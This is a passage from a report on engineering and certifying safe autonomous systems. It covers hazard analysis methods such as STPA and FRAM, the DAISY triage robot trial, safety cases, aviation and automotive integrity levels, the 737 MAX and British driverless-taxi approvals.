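A formal proof of safety applies to a model of the system, which may differ from the actual machine and its surroundings. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) reports discussions at a 2024 seminar, where experts stressed that such proofs depend on context. They doubted that formal models of neural networks would become feasible, but were more hopeful about components that plan routes and make decisions, and about simple monitors for the learned parts.

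Monitors can also check requirements while a machine is running. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. But tests on a physical arm exposed hardware limits that had not shown up in simulation, where the requirements had seemed to hold.

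Verification also assumes that the specification is correct. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether engineers built a system to its specification, which verification answers, from whether they built the right system. They cite a model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States, using the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. A proof that it predicted costs perfectly would not have revealed this.

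### Starting from the harm

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson devised, analysts first name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazardous situations that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each activity, showing the instructions that go out and the information that comes back. For each instruction, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or let it apply for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for possible causes, including mistaken beliefs, and write requirements to prevent them.

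For DAISY, one loss is avoidable harm to a waiting patient. The hazardous situation is that an urgently ill patient is in the waiting room and no clinician knows. The analysis below, again illustrative, covers the robot's instruction to return to the waiting room.

| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted | A patient who has finished stays in the bay, and a sicker one can't use it |
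| Given in the wrong circumstances | A patient with normal readings looks gravely ill, but nobody is there to see |
| Given at the wrong time | A patient leaves before repeating a doubtful measurement |
| Applies for too long | A patient is still waiting an hour later and has become much worse |

In the last example, the sensors, program and printer may all have worked. The clinician reads an accurate report but wrongly assumes it describes the patient's current condition. STPA would lead to requirements such as printing the time of each measurement and calling patients back for new readings after 30 minutes.

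Analysts found similar problems with MammoBot, a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives described the procedure together, and the researchers then applied STPA and a method for analysing software. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings of the system's state rather than broken components. But STPA does not guarantee a complete list of hazards. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues warn in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* that people's behaviour around assistive robots varies so much that it is hard to cover all the safety issues with STPA and similar methods at a reasonable cost.

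Analysts use the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, to find problems that normal variation can cause. They describe each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and controls, then ask how much it varies on ordinary days and how variations in different activities could combine. Suppose three DAISY bays together produce six reports an hour, and clinicians can usually read six an hour. On a busy night the clinicians manage only four, so after five hours ten reports are waiting, even though every bay and clinician is working normally. A hospital can use FRAM to find where it needs spare capacity, but the method doesn't give a probability of harm.

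### Watching people work

A diagram of a hospital's procedures may leave out what staff actually do. An official diagram of the cancer clinic, for example, would not have shown the nurse who sent unsigned chemotherapy orders to the pharmacy. Field observers watch people at work and ask why they do things as they do. Analysts can then correct the diagram by comparing it with the observers' description.

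DAISY's trial included some observation. York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals' *Scarborough Hospital introduces DAISY, the robot-assisted triage system* (2025) announced the pilot in March 2025. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The safety and performance of an automated robotic system (DAISY)* (2024), planned for 100 patients. A researcher would sit in the cubicle, help only on request, and then complete a questionnaire on how the patient engaged with the robot. The main aim was to learn whether patients accepted DAISY. The researchers also planned to compare its reports with clinicians' documented opinions. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, lists the study as completed on 31 March 2026.

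Patients kept their place in the normal triage queue, which protected them from the robot's mistakes but meant the trial could not show what happens when a department relies on DAISY to decide whom to see first. The trial excluded patients with reduced consciousness and those who could not operate the robot even with a carer's help, and the touchscreen was only in English. The trial was also small. If DAISY dangerously misjudged one patient in 100, a trial of 100 patients would have a 37 per cent chance of including no such case.

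### Asking the people affected

DAISY's developers had earlier interviewed nine health practitioners with experience of emergency departments. Most liked the idea, mainly because it could shorten waiting times. But they said they also judge patients by how they look, move and speak, and some described patients who were plainly unwell despite normal readings. They worried that the robot would misunderstand people with strong accents or poor hearing, and would miss signs of abuse or addiction. They also thought some patients might tell a robot about domestic violence that they would hide from a person. The nine had to imagine a system still under development, so their answers are better evidence of which effects to investigate than of how often those effects would occur.

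In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) presented the case of DAISY to 20 members of the British public, 17 of whom considered themselves part of a minority or marginalised group. The participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all of them feared some kind of harm. Their concerns included worse care, discrimination, and exclusion because of disability, language or cost. The researchers chose people with a wide range of views, so the study can't show how common each concern is among patients.

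People in the same organisation may also want different things from a machine. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people who work in British defence and security. Those in less senior positions tended to describe trust as handing a task over completely, while pilots wanted to keep ultimate control. The paper points out that trust changes with experience, whereas formal verification needs a fixed list of properties to check.

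### Turning concerns into rules

Calinescu and colleagues propose a five-stage process for turning such concerns into requirements. Developers list what the system can sense and do. Lawyers, ethicists, users and others then write rules for it, and software checks the rules for contradictions. Engineers build the rules into the system and finally verify that it follows them. Under this process, developers should cancel the project if any stage can't be completed.

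Checking the rules with software exposed two problems in the first version of the rule about falls. That version forbade the robot ALMI to call emergency support for four minutes if the user did not agree to the call. Another rule required a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounded one minute after a fall and the user did not agree to a call, the robot would have to call by the third minute but could not call before the fourth. The rule about falls also prevented the robot from calling help for unconscious people, who needed it most but could not agree to a call.

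Calinescu and colleagues solved both problems by shortening the ban to one minute and applying it only to users who respond to the robot. But the new rule protects a conscious person's refusal for one minute instead of four, and software can't determine whether that reduction is acceptable. The paper's later description of how the robot enforces the rule omits the condition that the user must be responsive, so a programmer who worked from that description would reintroduce the second fault.

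Other checks compare the rules with what people want the robot to achieve. In an example from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), a dressing robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It would therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although it should stay for at least 30. Teams applied these checks to 233 requirements in nine case studies. Even the 57 requirements that systematic questioning produced for a single system in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) were too many for the participants to check manually.

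### Comparing what the methods find

The next table compares FMEA and STPA on the problems with DAISY. It assumes that the FMEA covers only the robot's parts and that the STPA diagram includes patients and clinicians.

| Problem | FMEA | STPA | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oxygen sensor reads too high | Yes | Yes, as a cause of an unsafe instruction | Illustration |
| The patient gets worse after the measurements | No | Yes | Illustration |
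| The patient looks ill but has normal readings | No | Yes | Developers' interviews |
| The robot misunderstands a patient's accent | Yes, if speech recognition is on the list of parts | Yes | Developers' interviews |
| A patient tells the robot about abuse but would not tell a nurse | No | No | Developers' interviews |

The last row is a benefit, which neither method is meant to find. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of what to analyse. Engineers can also apply FMEA to the steps of a process, and would then probably ask what happens if a clinician reads a report late. Analysts using STPA are less likely to overlook that question, but they take longer to identify a faulty sensor.

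Controlled comparisons support the same conclusion. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and collision avoidance. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They identified a wider range of safety requirements with STPA, but it took beginners longer. Sulaman and colleagues later applied FMEA and STPA to a car's collision avoidance system. They found hazards of every main type with both methods, but more component failures with FMEA, and more software errors and slightly more problems in how components interact with STPA.

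These studies can't show what share of the hazards each method missed, because nobody has a complete list. Counting hazards also gives a trivial one the same weight as a fatal one, and finding more of them prevents accidents only if someone acts on the findings.

### Five sources of risk in an organisation

Macrae's framework covers questions that neither DAISY table includes, such as whether a hospital would act on a warning. Macrae developed it in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) from 48 documents about Uber's fatal crash in Tempe: 18 from the official investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports. Macrae labelled every relevant factor in each document, grouped similar labels into broader patterns, and compared the patterns with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns in five domains.

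| Domain | What it covers | Example from Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts and people depend on one another | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests |
| Organisational | Supervision, expertise and safety management | Nobody had the dedicated job of managing operational safety |
| Technological | The machine's abilities and limits | The cars reportedly needed human intervention every one to three miles |
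| Epistemic | What people know and how they learn | Serious near misses reportedly waited several days for review |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Staff could not halt testing over a safety concern |

The domains can reinforce one another. For example, Uber's leaders reportedly valued a high number of miles driven. This encouraged the switch to one operator per car, which left fewer people to notice strange behaviour.

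Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on one accident. Much of the evidence about culture comes from press reports, and people who know that a crash happened may find warning signs everywhere. Showing that these patterns cause accidents would require comparing Uber with similar companies that had no fatal crash. The framework is useful for suggesting questions, but it doesn't provide a score. A hospital might ask whether anyone would find out what later happened to patients whose DAISY reports raised no alarm, and whether a junior nurse would feel free to overrule a report.

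### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The evidence can come from both engineering and sociotechnical methods.

Suppose a hospital claims that urgently ill adults who use DAISY will usually get a clinician's attention within ten minutes. Tests show that the reports flag 95 per cent of such patients, and observers find that clinicians read 90 per cent of flagged reports in time. Assessing the claim requires both figures. If flagging and timely reading are independent, about 86 per cent of urgently ill patients get attention in time because of DAISY. The share would be lower if clinicians were slowest on the nights with the most arrivals of urgently ill patients.

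Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, explain why a safety case for an autonomous system can't rely on the specification alone. They describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its specification tells it to do. It has three causes:

- The surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe completely.
- The system itself is complex and hard to predict.
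- The system takes over decisions that used to depend on human interpretation and judgement.

With machine learning, a network can learn from examples what nobody can write down. Burton and colleagues argue that using it to get around the gap only moves the problem, since engineers must then show that the network learned what they intended. In their example, a network gives an object in one video frame an 83 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign.

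DAISY's readable rules reduce the second cause, but the other two remain. The intention is to find everyone who needs urgent care, while the specification is to apply rules to readings and answers, so it does not cover a patient who looks ill despite normal readings. Developers can narrow this gap by restricting where a system works, as driverless car companies do by limiting their cars to mapped districts. DAISY's trial similarly excluded some patients. Burton and colleagues point out that such restrictions also make a system less useful.

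The University of York publishes guidance on building these arguments. Its *Health and social care* describes AMLAS as the university's method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components. AMLAS's six stages cover the component's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. SACE would suit DAISY better, because clinicians wrote DAISY's central rules and many of its hazards arise outside the software.

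Safety cases also need maintenance. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that new field data, software and operating conditions can change the argument. Some researchers want to write safety cases in a form that computers can re-evaluate after each change. Others regard safety cases mainly as a way for people to explain risks to one another, and would use calculations only as supporting evidence.

### Confirmation bias

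Leveson objects that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who must argue that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is and may not look hard for evidence that it isn't. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after a safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

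Kroll and colleagues similarly think that AI developers often carry out audits and write documentation as rituals, without considering how these make anyone safer. Sound evidence can also come from the wrong setting. They recount that, before the fatal crashes of the 737 MAX, Boeing defended a new subsystem in the airliner by citing its record in a military tanker, where it worked differently.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod review condemned a badly prepared one and recommended improving them, not abolishing them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have developed methods for writing such arguments, ask authors to search for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each. For example, a reviewer of the DAISY argument might ask what happens when the printer tray is full of unread reports. Interviews and STPA are good sources of such questions,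 so STPA can improve safety cases even though Leveson, who developed it, criticises them.

The reply is convincing only if reviewers are independent and have the power to delay a project. An author who wants approval can also write down weak defeaters and dismiss them. A hospital could test its reviewers by planting a known hazard in a draft safety case and seeing whether they find it.

### NIST's combination of the two notions

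The US standards agency NIST uses both notions in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The framework takes its definition of reliability from an international standard. This is the classical engineering definition without the reference to probability, but the framework also describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical". It treats validity and reliability as the foundation of trustworthiness, and lists safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness separately.

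The framework accounts for the social setting mainly through the order of its steps. An organisation first maps the system's context, including who will use it and whom it may affect, then measures the risks and decides how to manage them. A fourth function, governance, assigns responsibility throughout. For DAISY, mapping should reveal that some patients can't use a touchscreen, and the organisation would then measure the failure rate for them separately. The framework is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so two hospitals could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same robot.

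NIST's evaluation documents from 2026 are narrower. The draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* covers choosing standard sets of test questions, running the tests and reporting the results. A companion report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the test questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. These methods could help estimate how often a language model would misread patients' descriptions of their symptoms, if the test descriptions resembled those of real patients, but they would not measure how long a report sits in the printer tray.

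## Certifying a product against its requirements

A hospital can choose whether to use NIST's framework, but an airline can't carry passengers in a new airliner until a regulator has certified its design. To get a certificate, engineers first assess how much harm each failure could cause. They then give each part an integrity level, a grade for how much assurance it needs, which determines how thoroughly they must design, test and document it. An assessor then checks that they did the work.

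### From hazard to integrity level

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classify failures in an airliner's systems by their worst effect and set a maximum probability for each class. DO-178C, the standard that manufacturers normally follow for aircraft software, matches each class to a software level. Each level has a list of objectives, such as checking that the code meets its requirements.

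| Worst effect of a failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
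| None | No limit | E | 0 |

Higher levels also require more independent checking. At Level A, someone other than the developer must check 30 of the objectives, compared with 18 at Level B. The tests are also more demanding at higher levels. Suppose a program deploys reverse thrust only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. At Level C, the tests must run every line of code. At Level B, they must also make the whole condition both true and false, which takes two tests. At Level A, they must also show that each of the three inputs can change the result by itself, which takes at least four of the eight possible input combinations.

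IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that works continuously, the lowest level requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and the highest less than one in 100 million. Fisher and colleagues note that the standard recommends formal methods for software at every level except the lowest.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers score each hazard for the severity of the injuries (1 to 3), for how often a car is in a situation where the fault would matter (1 to 4), and for how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard's table gives the same result as adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives the strictest level, D; totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A; and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

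Because of the last score, the level depends on people as well as on the car. Suppose a fault in a part could cause a fatal crash in everyday driving. The part needs only Level B if at least 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the crash, but Level D if fewer than 90 per cent could. A driverless taxi has no driver to rely on, so the same part may need a higher level in the taxi than in an ordinary car.

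### Why software has no certified failure rate

At Level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Neither ISO 26262 nor DO-178C sets a numerical target for software because, as Butler and Finelli's argument about testing time implies, no developer could demonstrate that the software met it. Assessors therefore examine how the developers produced the program. *Watching the Watchmaker*, by the sociologist Downer (2009), quotes the computer scientist John Rushby as writing that we look at "how hard we tried" because we can't measure how well we have done.

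Researchers have proposed certifying a measured failure rate instead. Fisher and colleagues describe methods from the 1980s and 1990s in which engineers model how people will use a program, generate tests that match this use, record the failures and certify the resulting estimate. This can work for modest targets, such as one failure in 10,000 hours, which takes about 30,000 hours of testing to check.

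The link between the work a level requires and how often failures happen is weaker than the levels suggest. A catastrophic failure is allowed to happen only a hundredth as often as a hazardous one, but Level A adds just two objectives and 12 independent checks to Level B. No calculation shows that this extra work makes failures a hundred times rarer. A Level A certificate is evidence that careful people checked the program in prescribed ways, and how much confidence it deserves depends on how programs with such certificates have performed.

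### What learned components break

DO-178C requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. A reviewer can then spot missing functions and functions that nobody asked for. This tracing doesn't work for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a reviewer can't point to the weights that implement "recognise a person pushing a bicycle".

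Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so testing it on a single image may execute nearly every line. A developer could report almost complete coverage without learning whether the network recognises people at night.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) similarly says that engineers of conventional systems break down each requirement into more detailed ones until they can write the code, but that this may not fully describe how a learned component behaves. Fisher and colleagues add that existing methods often assume engineers can complete a finite list of hazards in advance and that the list will not change during the system's life. A system that keeps learning in service can create new hazards after the assessor has signed the list.

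Sifakis (2026) concludes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components alone can't currently guarantee a failure rate of around one per 100 million hours, which is also the hardware target for Level D. Engineers can place a learned component behind a simple monitor that they can verify by conventional methods. For example, a monitor might stop a drone from flying below a fixed height, whatever its neural network outputs. But this works only for dangers that a simple program can recognise. A monitor that had to catch every pedestrian the network missed would need to recognise pedestrians better than the network does.

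### How newer standards respond

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. A working camera may fail to show a pedestrian against a low sun, or a specification may leave out a situation the car will meet. The design of Uber's car in Tempe, for example, did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Developers following the standard sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then reduce the risk in the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example by driving on roads, though they can never be sure how many remain.

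ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, including how training data is chosen, how trained models are tested and how they are monitored after release. ISO issued it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which can be published before experts have agreed on a full standard. ISO reviews such specifications after three years, so it will have to decide what to do with this one by the end of 2027.

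UL 4600, first published in 2020, takes a third approach by requiring the developer of an autonomous product to write a safety case. Koopman, who disputed Waymo's account of the school bus incidents, was its main author. The standard lists many topics that the case must address or explain leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe a particular technology, a number of test miles or an acceptable level of risk. This makes it easier to apply to new designs than a fixed test, but an assessor has to judge whether the case's argument is good enough.

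Aviation has moved more slowly. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), explained why engineers couldn't reliably apply existing standards to AI. The committee then began drafting a standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, which still lists the standard as a draft. Supporting reports, including one on systems that learn by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

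EASA is writing the rules that such a standard would help manufacturers meet. It published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and new draft guidance in June 2026. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

| Document | What it adds | Status at the start of December 2026 |
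|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Published 2024, as a specification |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Third edition published 2023 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft |
| EASA's first proposal | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed November 2025 |
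| EASA's concept paper, issue 3 | Guidance on assuring AI | Proposed June 2026 |

EASA wants manufacturers to declare the conditions in which a learned component will work, and then to show that its data represent those conditions and that it performs well on new and disturbed inputs. This partly makes up for the missing link between requirements and code by linking requirements to data. An assessor can check that a dataset contains 10,000 images of runways in rain, but has to judge whether those images resemble the rain pilots will meet. The data also don't show how pilots will use the component. EASA warns that pilots may trust its output too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

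### Certifying decisions in three layers

These standards mostly concern how engineers develop a system. Fisher and colleagues focused on the system's decisions, and proposed dividing them into three layers that assessors could check by different methods. Their main examples come from aviation.

| Layer | Decisions | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Continuous control, such as an autopilot holding its height | Physical skills, through simulations, tests and proofs that the controls are stable |
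| Rules | Following set procedures, such as the rules of the air | Whether decisions obey the rules, through formal verification and monitors in flight |
| Principles | Unexpected situations, including when to break a rule | Whether the software follows stated priorities, through formal verification or staged dilemmas |

A failing drone might use its reactions to stay level, while its rules forbid it to cross a certain boundary. If crossing that boundary is the only way to avoid crashing in a populated area, its principles should lead it to warn air traffic control and cross. Researchers had already verified a drone's decision-making software against some of the rules of the air, and had tried ranking outcomes to guide it in situations the rules didn't cover.

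Fisher and colleagues suggest finding requirements by studying how people qualify for the same job. A trainee pilot takes a written exam, but software could store the answers without being able to apply them, so an assessor would test it in simulated flights instead. Assessors must also look for qualities that nobody checks in a human pilot, such as noticing that a wing has come off or wanting to survive. When an engine exploded on one flight and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. A designer replacing the pilot with software would have to include this ability in the requirements.

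Regulators would also have to specify how much work a system must do. An automated air traffic controller could prevent every collision by grounding every aircraft. Fisher and colleagues would rule this out by requiring a minimum level of traffic or a maximum wait for take-off. A driverless taxi that stopped for every plastic bag would fail a similar requirement.

The existing written rules that make the middle layer look easiest to certify are less precise than they seem. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) points out that simply replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" in a highway code leaves its requirements ambiguous. It describes a project to formalise German traffic rules, including one that forbids endangering anyone behind when changing lanes to overtake. To check a car against this rule, someone has to decide how close the following driver may be, and at what speed,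 before the manoeuvre endangers them.

The layers also share the same perception, so a perfect rule would not have helped the Waymo car in Austin that accepted a remote worker's wrong answer. Waymo's school bus violations suggest that Fisher and colleagues were too optimistic in considering existing techniques and regulations sufficient for the reactions and rules layers of self-driving cars.

Most of what has followed the framework is research. In a June 2026 report from a workshop that Fisher took part in, Farrell and colleagues describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and still list adequate evidence for certification among the challenges. They also note that software with explicit rules and goals is often easier to inspect and verify, but learned software usually copes better with large problems. This trade-off affects the framework because assessors can formally check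 its upper two layers only if developers keep the decisions in them explicit. EASA's proposed categories depend on how far people remain involved in the decisions, not on the framework's layers.

### Judging people, histories and small changes

Downer (2017) doubts that even conventional certification works the way regulators describe it. *The Aviation Paradox* makes the same points as Butler and Finelli about testing time and duplicated parts, and adds that nobody can be sure how closely a test resembles real use. Even a slight mismatch matters when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

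Testing a jet engine against bird strikes seems simple but takes a lot of judgement. Engineers run the engine at high power and fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon. They have to choose how many birds to fire, how big, how fast and at which part of the engine. The FAA set the speed at 200 knots and argued that faster birds would put less stress on the fan blades, but a pilots' association disputed this. If the FAA was wrong, an engine could pass the test and still fail after an ordinary bird strike.

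Downer concedes that most official predictions about new airliners have been right, although this reasoning implies that they should often be wrong. He argues that regulators rely less on tests than they claim. A new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown for millions of hours, so the FAA can check that the changes are harmless and expect similar reliability. Manufacturers adopted computerised flight controls and new composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also investigate accidents in detail and correct the faults they find. Airliners have rounded windows because two Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the corners of their square windows, a weakness that pressure tests had missed.

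Downer's counter-example is Concorde, a radically new design that had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. He considers that rate at least ten times worse than that of conventional airliners. The comparison rests on a single crash, and an aircraft that averaged one crash per million flights would still have a 5 per cent chance of crashing within 50,000. Concorde's record is therefore consistent with Downer's argument but is only weak evidence for it.

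Downer also argues that the FAA judges engineers because it lacks the knowledge to judge everything they build. The agency authorises experienced employees of the manufacturers to approve much of the work on its behalf. The number of these employees rose by 330 per cent between 1980 and 1992, while the FAA's own certification staff grew by 31 per cent. Congress's auditors estimated in 1993 that the authorised employees did 90 to 95 per cent of the regulatory work. An internal review in 1989 had found that FAA staff didn't know the 747-400's flight management system well enough to contribute to its test requirements.

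The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, since the manufacturer pays the people who approve its aircraft. Defenders reply that crashes are bad for business. After several accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument plausible but incomplete, because a company that has staked its future on a new aircraft is also under pressure to finish it on time.

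Downer's account implies that, besides the documents, an assessor needs to know whether the engineers are competent and free to report bad news, and whether the new design is similar enough to the old one for the old one's history to be relevant evidence. The engineering evidence still has value on this account, because a regulator who trusts an engineer partly because of that engineer's careful tests is still relying on tests.

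### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 as a new version of an airliner that had flown for nearly 50 years, so by Downer's reasoning its reliability should have been easy to predict. The Ford School's *Boeing 737 MAX* explains that its larger engines had to sit further forward on the wings, which made the nose pitch up in some stages of flight. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crews could not overcome it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

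The certification depended on Boeing's assumption, reported by the NTSB in September 2019, that crews would treat an unwanted MCAS activation like any other runaway of the tail controls, for which they had a procedure. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but without simulating the sensor fault that triggered MCAS in the accidents. That fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to work out at once.

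This assumption affected the hazard rating. Boeing rated unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". That rating was reasonable only if pilots responded as expected, much as a car part can have a lower safety integrity level under ISO 26262 if drivers can avoid the crash. A "catastrophic" rating would have required the designers to show that no single fault could cause the failure, but MCAS relied on one sensor at a time.

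The rating depended heavily on the pilots. Suppose 350 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, and unwanted activations happen once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for major failures. The fleet would have one about every 36 days. If 99 in 100 crews recovered, there would be a crash about once in ten years, but if only nine in ten did, there would be one about every year. After the first accident, the FAA estimated that the fleet, if left uncorrected, could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, according to a later report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction.

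MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) recounts US Congressman Sam Graves's argument that pilots trained in the United States would have handled both emergencies. Even if that were true, Boeing sold the aircraft to airlines around the world, so its assessment needed to hold for the crews who would fly it. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that Boeing treated pilots as the backup for MCAS but did not explain in the manual how the software worked or how little time they had. Presenting the MAX as a minor upgrade saved airlines the cost of simulator training.

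The FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing made the error harder to catch. The US Transportation Department's Inspector General found weaknesses in both this delegation and the FAA's certification process. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the Inspector General they did not.

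The case supports Downer's claim that certification depends on trust, since the FAA relied on Boeing's account of the software and the pilots. It also shows a weakness in relying on small design changes. Most of the aircraft was familiar, but its long history provided no evidence about a new program that could repeatedly push the nose down. Downer acknowledges in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification", so a manufacturer has some freedom to present a large change as a small one.

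An engineer could draw a different lesson. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, not to the limits of engineering knowledge. A reviewer who simulated the failure of one sensor, with all the resulting alarms, could have found the problem before the first flight. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares two sensors and acts only once per event. In this case more direct technical scrutiny would have helped, even if it could never establish a failure rate of one per billion hours.

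The assessment also needed checking after the aircraft entered service. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* says that no systematic process ensures that the assumptions in safety assessments remain valid throughout an aircraft's operational life. Investigators may re-examine these assumptions after an accident. The first crash gave Boeing and the FAA strong evidence against the assumed pilot response more than four months before the second.

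### The defence from aviation's record

Defenders of the system can point out that such cases are rare. Downer calls civil aviation's safety record over recent decades "little short of astonishing" and says the rate of accidents from technical failures implies that critical systems run for more than a billion hours between failures. This evidence comes from ordinary service, so it doesn't depend on the tests and calculations that Downer criticises. The process has usually kept dangerous designs away from passengers, even if it has theoretical weaknesses.

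Auditors' figures quoted by Downer show a similar pattern. Of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 with known causes, 12.5 per cent came from failures of the aircraft's design or systems and 71.7 per cent from human error. But an accident's category depends on who assigns the cause. Under Graves's argument, the MAX crashes would count as human error, although changing the software removed the hazard.

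The safety record of airliners is strong evidence that rules, experienced engineers, cautious design, trained crews and accident investigation work together, but weaker evidence for any one of them. A drone company that followed DO-178C exactly, but had inexperienced engineers, a new design and no pilots on board, would reproduce only part of what made airliners reliable.

Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which are few and differ so much that one plant's history is a poor guide to another's. Driverless taxis fall between the two. A company may run thousands of nearly identical cars and collect millions of miles each week, which gives it the service history that reactors lack. But it may replace the driving software several times a year, while airliner manufacturers have spent almost 70 years refining the same basic design.

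## Permission to operate and continuing supervision

A company that updates its driving software several times a year may soon be running a version that no assessor has examined. Regulators can respond by approving the company as well as the car, limiting the approval to a particular service and place, and keeping the power to withdraw it. In aviation, the FAA already certifies each type of aircraft and separately certifies each airline after examining its managers, maintenance, training and manuals. It can stop an airline from flying even if it finds no fault in the aircraft.

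Permission to operate can cover matters that no test of a car would reveal, such as whether a taxi company employs enough remote operators. Officials must also judge whether the company is honest, competent and solvent, which they cannot express as a failure rate.

### Four approvals in Britain

A driverless taxi in Britain will need up to four approvals under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* and the existing law on vehicle standards.

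| Approval | What officials examine |
|---|---|
| Type approval | The car's technical safety and cyber security |
| Authorisation | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally in stated places and conditions |
| Operator licence | Whether a company can detect and deal with problems on journeys with no responsible person in the car |
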